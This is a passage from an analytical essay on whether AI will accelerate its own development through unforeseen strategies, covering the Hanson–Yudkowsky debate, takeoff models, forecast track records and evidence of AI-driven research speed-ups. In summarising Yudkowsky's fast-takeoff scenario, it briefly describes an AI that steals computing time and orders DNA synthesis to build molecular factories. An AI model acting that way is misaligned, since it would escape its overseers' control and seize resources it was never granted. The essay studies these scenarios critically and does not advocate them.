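Hanson's contribution to the 1998 debate included a reason to expect progress to slow down. He described a picture that he thought some people had in mind, in which a single engineer works on making itself 1 percent smarter. Being smarter lets it do the next 1 percent faster, and the task stays equally hard. If the first improvement takes a week, the total time for all the improvements is:

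1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 101 weeks

The engineer would make infinitely many improvements in less than two years. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, so Hanson expected the task to get harder. If every improvement is 1 percent harder than the last, each one takes a week, and intelligence keeps doubling about every 70 weeks. If every improvement is 2 percent harder, progress slows, and after 70 improvements each takes about two weeks.

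Hanson drew his evidence from people. Students get better at learning as they learn, yet the value of extra schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose steadily throughout the twentieth century, and computers made engineers much more productive, but neither made Moore's law speed up. He added that a mind that thinks faster or better makes some kinds of production cheaper, which would give the world economy a one-time boost but not necessarily raise its growth rate afterwards.

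Yudkowsky reasonably replies that in most of these cases the brains stayed the same. Humans invented farming, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI can run on more hardware and rewrite its own software. He argues from evolution that better brains did not become dramatically harder to find, since natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from blind selection among primates, whose brains may have been far from the point where they become hard to improve.

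In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues in more detail against the claim that AI intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Even exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. Defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore often assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18.

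Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now late 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion.

He also argues that good ideas get harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Even Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept putting more money and people into semiconductor research, whose productivity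 fell 18-fold.

But falling productivity does not by itself prevent acceleration, because successful AI research also increases the number of researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* studies this with a simple economic model. (Forethought is a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI.) The important quantity in such models is *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

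- With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long, so progress accelerates.
- With *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long, so progress slows down.

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, but the growing workforce makes up for it in the first. In Thorstad's own example, Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity fell 18-fold and progress stayed steady, research effort must have risen about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That makes *r* about 5. These figures would imply strong acceleration if better chips had designed their successors without other help. But they couldn't do this, and a chip with twice as many components is not twice as good at research, so *r* for AI software may be far lower.

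Thorstad's other point, that growth has to be sustained, is harder to answer, because *r* can fall as the easy improvements run out. Unforeseen strategies could help, and the advocate of the argument is in effect claiming that there are other easy improvements that today's researchers don't know about. There may be, but they too may get harder to find, and claiming that they exist doesn't provide the strong evidence that Thorstad asks for. However, the argument requires much less growth than the hypothesis he attacks, since forecasts could turn out far too slow even if growth flattened long before AI was a thousand times as intelligent as people.

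### How takeoff models handle the unknown

Sandberg (2010) reviewed the existing models of a technological singularity and found that even small increasing returns, where each extra unit of input yields more than the last, tend to produce radical growth. Growth also becomes extremely rapid if minds can be copied. But in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Sandberg noted that there were hardly any models of an intelligence explosion. He thought modelling one might be the hardest problem of all, because it seems to require some way to put limits on the abilities and growth rates of superhuman minds.

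Forethought's forecasts mostly avoid the problem by using measured trends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. By the paper's estimates, AI models were becoming about 10 times cheaper to run each year at a given level of ability, and the supply of chips for running them was growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 25-fold annual growth in the number of AI researchers. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort therefore starts to grow far faster than ever before.

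Every factor in this calculation is a known mechanism. The paper mentions technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated, but lists them among the dangers rather than the causes of speed. It also does not estimate how fast research effort would grow once AIs became smarter than people, and notes only that growth could be much faster. So the forecast leaves out the contribution of unforeseen strategies, which is the subject of this argument, as well as any unforeseen obstacles.

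Another Forethought model is meant to account for unknowns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates how much progress would follow once AI had automated AI research. The model's core is four lines of code, run many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that represent the researchers' uncertainty. It gives a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years of progress would.

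One input is how far AI could improve before reaching its limits. To estimate this, the researchers interviewed people about ways a machine might learn more efficiently than a human brain, such as having better data, and asked them to guess the size of each gain. After a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental improvements might exist, the researchers added a factor of 3 to 30 to cover them. The gains totaled 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. The researchers lowered the upper figure to 10, partly because they might have counted some gains twice. At the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year, this is 4 to 10 years of progress.

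A reader of the model asked why the allowance for further improvements was 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely restrict it. The model's author agreed that this allowance, which essentially covered all other possible improvements, was "especially ungrounded". He also agreed that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He still thought a rough model was more useful than none, because others could see the assumptions and change them.

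Widening this range would change how far AI can go more than how fast it gets there. The author thought it quite plausible that *r* was already below 1. In that case progress would slow down long before it reached the limit, so it would make little difference whether the limit was 10 or 20 orders of magnitude away. Even if *r* began above 1, he thought there was a good chance that it would fall below 1 along the way, particularly if AI researchers multiplied much faster than the chips they need for experiments. In such a model, an unforeseen strategy would speed up progress by raising *r* or the initial boost to research, and an unforeseen obstacle would slow it down by lowering them. Forecasters who take the argument seriously should therefore also widen their ranges for *r* and the initial boost, in both directions.

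### One step or a hundred

Even if unforeseen strategies make AI improve faster, the gains may not be sudden. An AI can become ten times as capable through 100 successive improvements of about 2.3 percent each. If these are spread over two years, there is about one improvement a week, and the graph of the AI's capability looks smooth. A single discovery at the end of the two years could produce the same tenfold gain. Someone who knew only the AI's capability at the start and end couldn't tell which had happened, but people living through the second case would have had no warning.

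A tenfold gain can also come from a mix, such as one discovery that doubles capability and 70 improvements of 2.3 percent each. The graph would then show one clear jump in the middle of steady growth.

Small improvements can also arrive very quickly. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson argued that progress in AI seemed to depend on lots of little insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery increased astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why the rate would increase like that. If the 100 improvements of 2.3 percent came in two months instead of two years, capability would rise by about 4 percent a day. That may well be too fast for a government to respond to, but capability would not jump from one day to the next, and none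 of the improvements would have to be unforeseeable.

An unforeseen strategy can cause a jump only if the discovery behind it is large. Yudkowsky's early case for a fast takeoff relied on a few such "big wins". His 2013 report describes the extreme version, a simple trick that gives its finder superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology within five seconds, and says that even he does not find it plausible. AlphaEvolve's improvements to AI so far have been small, such as a 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time. In odds chess, Leela also usually wins by exploiting many small mistakes by its opponent.

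Yudkowsky also thought that any particular advance was unlikely to start an intelligence explosion, because people had built many improved AI programs and none had started one. He mentions Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After 98 failures, for example, that chance is 1 percent, but the chance of at least one success in the next 100 tries is about 50 percent. The rule assumes that we knew nothing at the outset, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they show how someone can expect an explosion eventually without expecting it from any given discovery.

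A small discovery can matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold. A slight change in Fermi's pile took *k* above 1, and a slight improvement in AI research methods might likewise take *r* above 1. Crossing the threshold changes the direction of the curve without causing an immediate jump. When Fermi's team pulled out the last rod, the neutron count began to climb from its existing level.

The second requirement is that the discovery be quick to apply. Changing a running program may take minutes, but a better way to train AI may not help anyone until a new training run is finished, which can take months. Each round of AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini took that long.

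Experiments and hardware can cause further delays. Max More, another of the commentators in 1998, pointed out that even an extremely fast thinker would have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people and organisations. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Suppose a project takes 24 months, with 18 spent thinking and 6 spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still take 6 months, which is only four times as fast. To go faster, it would have to learn the same things from fewer or shorter experiments. A smarter mind might well find ways to do this, but how much time they would save depends on the subject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where reasoning and simulation can achieve a lot, and less in drug development and particle physics.

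Yudkowsky's own scenario for a fast takeoff includes some waiting. The AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals time on other computers. It then learns to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories and much faster processors. He mentions laboratories that deliver in 72 hours, so ten rounds of orders, each depending on the results of the last, would take a month. Humans have since achieved one of these steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020, but nobody has yet used it to build molecular factories. A superintelligence might have got much more out of the same discovery, but this very large advance did not lead to a jump in what humans could build.

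In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe one type in which AI improves only software, a second in which it also improves chip technology, and a third in which it also builds more chip factories. They expect the second and third to start more gradually than the first, although both could eventually become very fast. An unforeseen strategy is therefore most likely to cause a jump if it involves only software and works on existing chips.

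Finally, a gain can be sudden for one company and gradual for the world. In what Yudkowsky calls an extremely local takeoff, the few leading projects keep their research secret. One finds a basic improvement in its algorithms that the others lack, and its AI improves so fast that a seven-day lead is enough to shut out its rivals. In an extremely global takeoff, AI systems are similar enough to share improvements, and most owners earn more by selling a discovery than by hiding it, so nobody gets far ahead. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local version because he expected very large returns from self-improvement. But he had come to take the global version more seriously, partly because of Hanson's arguments and partly because chess programs had improved faster once their developers published the code.

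## How forecasts based on known mechanisms have fared

Step 4 of the argument is that forecasts based on known mechanisms underestimate the speed of progress. Many forecasts about AI can now be checked, and most of the recent ones did underestimate it. But this can happen for reasons unrelated to smarter minds. People may spend more on computing power than the forecaster expected, or a company may finally get an old idea to work. The error directly supports the argument only if the extra speed came from strategies that AI devised and people could not have foreseen.

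### Trends and what causes them

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to make such forecasts. Hanson thought new theories were far too easy to invent, so he wanted to test each one on familiar matters first, where mistakes show up quickly. Yudkowsky quotes him as saying in 2008, "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." For a distant subject such as advanced AI, Hanson would use only concepts that had already proved reliable.

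In experiments on planning, people who estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping do better if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture each step, because picturing the steps makes them too optimistic. Psychologists call this comparison with similar past cases the outside view. It can produce dramatic forecasts. Hanson applied it to AI by listing four times when growth had sped up: the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He concluded that another speed-up was perhaps overdue, and that it would make the economy double every week to every month.

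Yudkowsky's answer comes from economics. For years, while the central bank of the United States was trying to hold inflation down, high inflation had gone with low unemployment, and a government seemed able to reduce one by accepting more of the other. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation and adjusted to it, and the old relationship no longer held. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now called the Lucas critique, that people can safely rely on a trend only while its causes stay the same.

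Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law. He once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his graph showed computers improving at the same rate even after a $1,000 machine was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Human engineers had produced the trend, so faster engineers should produce a faster one. If computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on the computers they are improving, the next doublings take 9 months, 4.5 months and so on:

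18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

This calculation implies that computers would become infinitely fast in three years. Yudkowsky does not believe the figure, but he thinks progress would speed up. He thought Hanson's estimates would be too low for the same reason, since they left out faster, larger and better-designed minds. In response to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible, since nearly every model leaves out something important.

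Both methods give their users a lot of freedom. Kurzweil compared the arrival of AI with the progress of computer chips, Hanson with farming and industry, and someone in an online discussion with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky thinks such disagreement is a sign that the new case is too unlike the old ones. He also concedes that a model of underlying causes is hard to fit to limited data and can go wrong in many places.

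The Lucas critique gives good reason to expect trends to break once AI does the research, but it does not depend on unforeseeable strategies. Faster researchers are a known mechanism that forecasters can model, as Yudkowsky does in his calculation.

### How often technologies have jumped

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of how often technological progress jumps ahead of its past trend. The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and then rose by 150 units in a single step, the jump would be about 150 years. Across 37 trends, the group found ten events that clearly caused a jump of more than 100 years in at least one trend.

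Several of the ten jumps needed no new knowledge. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had a main span of 3,500 feet, while the previous longest was 1,850. It was a much bigger version of an old design, the suspension bridge. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was likewise an enormous version of a ship that builders already knew how to make. Other jumps depended on recent discoveries. The atomic bomb of 1945 relied on nuclear fission, which physicists had discovered less than seven years earlier. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at up to 93 degrees above absolute zero, which no theory had predicted.

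Sudden gains do happen, and some rest on facts that an earlier forecaster could not have known. They are also rare, given that many of the trends ran for decades or centuries. They may be even rarer than the count of ten implies, because AI Impacts looked partly at trends that people had proposed as likely to contain a jump. Humans made all of these discoveries, so we can't infer from the survey how often a smarter mind would make them.

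### The Olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that takeoff will be smoother. He expects that before any AI has an overwhelming effect on the world, a slightly worse AI will have had a large one. He also expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95 percent of the technology might not have even 10 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go.

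Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at an ordinary pace until AI suddenly ended the world, so ordinary growth up to now doesn't favor his view or Christiano's. They needed a question that would be resolved sooner, and chose whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, by 2025. In early 2022 Christiano recorded an 8 percent chance that it would, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent.

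In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano had, so the result should double the odds in favor of his view. If AI had fallen short, the ratio of their probabilities would have been 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favor. A single result like this can't settle much. Both men had also thought gold unlikely, so both underestimated the pace of progress.

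The surprise came from training large language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. With enough of this training, the models learned to reason at length before answering. Large language models and reinforcement learning both existed when Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded their forecasts, but few people foresaw how much the combination would achieve. This is some evidence that forecasters overlook new methods, although humans devised this one.

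### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, went back through the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and scored the predictions that later events had tested. Five seemed fairly clear:

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly less likely than not | Yudkowsky |
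| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Increasingly | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI carry over to others? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |
| Would better algorithms matter more than computing power? | Yes, by far | No | Hanson |

The last disagreement is the most important for forecasts of speed. Yudkowsky guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a person's. If so, an AI might become vastly more capable by finding better algorithms, without waiting for new machines. Instead, companies spent enormous sums on chips and trained much larger networks. 1a3orn judged that Hanson came out a little ahead overall, but that a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

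Commenters disputed several of the verdicts. One pointed out that developers usually train each new model from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected about sharing. Another argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips, because with the right algorithms they would soon have built the hardware. A third said that Hanson's admiration for Cyc implied that general training on huge amounts of text would not work. The original predictions were probably too vague to be strong evidence, since people still disagree about who was right even though the outcome is known.

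Later evidence has moved the score in both directions. Hanson had stressed accumulated knowledge, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that it mattered more than design. They combined the publicly known training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public collections of text from the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. (These were small training runs, and the tests were fairly easy.)

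The leading companies now guard their methods closely. When METR studied Anthropic's progress for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed details that it thought could speed up other developers. That precaution makes sense only if improvements carry over from one company's AI to another's, as Hanson said they would. But Yudkowsky thought secrecy was one of the conditions under which a single project might pull far ahead. AI has also begun to speed up AI research. This was central to Yudkowsky's case, and Hanson doubted that a small group could achieve it.

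Yudkowsky's biggest forecasting mistake was to greatly underrate what people could achieve by buying more chips, which was a known mechanism. He expected unforeseen discoveries to make AI progress surprisingly fast.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-range forecasts are easier to score because they include numbers. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through a newsletter about AI, predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025.

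| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
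| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too fast and three were too slow. The revenue forecast was the furthest off, partly because it started from an outdated figure. The true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Customers also bought more than anyone expected, so revenue grew 4.8-fold in the following year, when many of the forecasters had expected it to double or triple.

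These people were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most other groups did worse. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best record at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months would have done well.

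Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

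Todd gives two reasons for being so far off. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also added percentage points when he should have multiplied. At low scores, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent, adding two points for each of the next four steps gives a forecast of 12 percent, but a score that keeps doubling will reach 64. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

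Neither mistake came from failing to imagine a new kind of strategy. Todd had the right trend but did not trust it enough. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, made months earlier from similar information, was that AI would reach 40 percent a year before Todd expected it to reach 32 percent. How well extrapolation worked therefore depended on which trend people extended and how they extended it.

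Mathematical research is a harder case for defenders of extrapolation. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a great open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by the end of 2027, because he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

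Here experts badly underestimated what AI could find, as step 1 would lead us to expect. But step 4 is about AI's own progress, and AI became this good at mathematics because developers trained it with more computing power and more reinforcement learning, both known causes of progress.

Reinforcement learning also seems to explain most of the speed-up in AI progress since 2024. Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four broad measures of capability and found strong evidence that it had on three. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for models trained to reason at length and one for all the others. The reasoning models began with a single jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A forecaster in early 2023 who knew only about larger models and more text would have left out the effect of reinforcement learning.

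### Longer tasks

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. As Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) recount, METR found in 2025 that the time horizon had been doubling every seven months since 2019. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

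The latest figures are well above that trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. It now doubles about every 3.6 months. Extending the 2025 figure by 20 months at two different rates gives:

- Doubling every seven months: 2^(20/7), or about 7 hours
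- Doubling every four months: 2^(20/4), or 32 hours

The seven-month trend gives a forecast almost four times too low. But progress had already sped up by early 2025, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time from the original plot as four months. A forecast using that figure would have been slightly too high. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since then. If the current pace continued, the horizon would pass 167 hours, a working month, in the second half of 2027.

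The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, attributes the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answers. Models lag where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If AI were finding its own unforeseen routes to greater capability, its progress would have no obvious reason to be fastest where the known training method works best.

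### A steeper fall in loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives pretraining figures that AI companies usually keep secret. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text before any reinforcement learning. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. At that rate, the loss fell more in the nine months to November than in the previous four years.

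This is surprising because of what researchers call scaling laws. They have found that, for a given training method, loss follows a formula of this kind:

loss = floor + *a* × (computing power)^(−*b*)

*a* and *b* are positive constants, and the floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. If that fraction is a tenth and the model starts 1.00 above the floor, three such increases lower the loss by 0.10, 0.09 and 0.081. So if computing power grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly. A steep acceleration in that fall means that OpenAI increased its computing power much faster than before, or changed its method or data.

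OpenAI may just have caught up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all the improvements it had saved up and use chips for which it had lacked a working training method. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks any more exciting explanation has to be more convincing than this one.

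A delay of this kind would make the graph flat at first and steep afterwards, but it probably can't explain the whole fall. The fall since the start of 2024 averages about 0.06 a year, which is still between two and three times the earlier rate. Larger training runs, which gw also mentions, could account for the rest. So could better methods, some of which AI may have helped to find. But Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think AI's discoveries were already causing the fall in 2026.

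It is also unclear how much the fall matters for what models can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this discrepancy, which is that models differ in how well they use extra output, meaning the text they write while working on a problem.

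### AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. METR's assessment, which drew on internal data, concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for more than half of the increase, progress without AI's help would be less than 1.5 times as fast as before.

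Outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

A rival explanation, which requires no help from AI, is that Anthropic may have been late to benefit from the training method behind reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares the companies one by one on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and AI was still too weak at research to have caused the change. Anthropic's rate did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI's help had caused a second speed-up on top of the one from reasoning models, the industry's leading edge should now be moving about four times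 as fast as it did originally, but it is not.

This objection is serious, but it does not rule out a large contribution from AI, and both causes may well have played a part. Two companies can speed up by similar amounts for different reasons, and METR's own experiment on making training code run faster showed that current models save researchers a lot of time on some tasks.

Tom Davidson, who works on models of takeoff at Forethought, similarly attributes part of the speed-up to AI doing research work and part to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He points out that if AI's work explains less of the speed-up, easier progress must explain more. He also takes the result as evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra researchers. He thinks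 such a shortage could still slow progress later, and he raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

In either case, the causes are known. AI writes code, runs experiments and speeds up software, much as many extra engineers would. In Epoch AI's tests, models that had to come up with research ideas mostly reused old ones. The evidence Anthropic withheld could include an improvement that no human researcher would have thought of, but nothing in the public record points to one.

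The speed-up fits the Lucas critique well. The researchers changed, and the trend seems to have changed with them, in the direction Yudkowsky expected. In 2008, however, he listed recursion and magic as separate sources of discontinuity, and the speed-up is evidence for recursion. Forecasters could include recursion, and some did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over more and more of the research that improves AI. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. By the estimate that Todd cites, events as a whole have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, so its forecast has so far been slightly too fast, even though it took recursion into account.

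## Whether the argument can be tested

Critics often call the argument from unforeseen strategies unfalsifiable, meaning that it is compatible with every possible observation. If they are right, the record of forecasts and discoveries hardly matters, because the argument would be just as strong if that record were completely different.

Critics complain that no observation counts against the argument, since its defenders can explain any lack of surprises by saying that the AI was not yet smart enough. They also complain that defenders use the argument to fill gaps, answering that the machine will find a mechanism for fast progress when nobody can name one. A third complaint is that the argument stops people from thinking any further.

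### When no surprise comes

EURISKO, a self-modifying program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, is an example of how the first complaint arises. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2008. The program solved problems with rules of thumb, which it could also use to rewrite its own rules. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then its improvements stopped leading to further improvements, and Lenat could not push it any further. Yudkowsky attributed this to EURISKO having started far below human intelligence and lacking insight.

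He may well be right, but nobody had said beforehand how smart a program has to be before its self-improvement takes off, so EURISKO's failure could not count against the idea. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the critical mass of intelligence, if there is one, is more than one AI researcher has or more than all of them have together. Without an answer, a defender of the idea can say that every disappointing system was not yet smart enough.

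This problem affects some steps of the argument more than others. Step 1 is close to a matter of logic, and anyone can check it against chess games. Step 2 says that some good strategies depend on facts we do not know. One example is enough to prove this, but failing to find one doesn't disprove it. Steps 3 and 4 are about how fast AI improves, which people can measure. They become testable once someone specifies how much faster AI will improve, by when, and how capable it has to be first.

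The history of technology can't replace those numbers, because it doesn't help us tell good ideas from bad ones. One of Yudkowsky's readers complained in 2008 that cranks cite it too. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can cite the airplane as easily as a rocket engineer could.

### Leaving the method blank

In a review critical of this kind of reasoning, Preston Estep invokes a Sidney Harris cartoon in which a scientist has written "Then a miracle occurs" in the middle of his equations, and a colleague suggests that he be more explicit about this step. Another critic complained that Yudkowsky and Soares admit in their 2025 book that people do not understand intelligence, then rely on smart machines that don't exist yet to build even smarter ones. One reader defended the book by pointing out that its title begins with "If". He added that it would be odd for a book against building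 such machines to explain how to build them.

A prediction can be reasonable even if it doesn't specify a method. We can believe that the chess program Stockfish will beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will play, because it has a long record of winning. AI has no comparable record of finding unforeseen ways to improve AI, so a prediction that it will do so deserves much less trust.

Even a correct prediction of this kind may be little help in judging when it will come true. Leonardo da Vinci rightly reasoned that people should be able to fly because birds can, but the first airplane flew about four hundred years later.

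People can also appeal to unknown possibilities to support whatever conclusion suits them. Someone who expects slow progress can appeal to an obstacle nobody has thought of, and someone who expects AI to be safe can appeal to a safety technique nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky objects to the appeal to safety techniques. In a September 2021 conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, published as a transcript, he said it was entirely reasonable to suspect that another surprising revolution would come before AI reached human-level generality. But he compared expecting one particular revolution, with particular benefits, to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball comes up 37.

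This seems right, and it applies to his own argument too. We can reasonably expect smarter machines to surprise us, but that doesn't justify counting on a jump of a particular size by a particular date.

### Whether it stops inquiry

In the 1990s Sandberg complained that many discussions of the singularity ended with someone saying that we cannot predict anything about the world after it. He compared this to religious believers ending an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God". Hanson agreed, writing in 1998 that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for a great many smart people. He said that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyze what would happen, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

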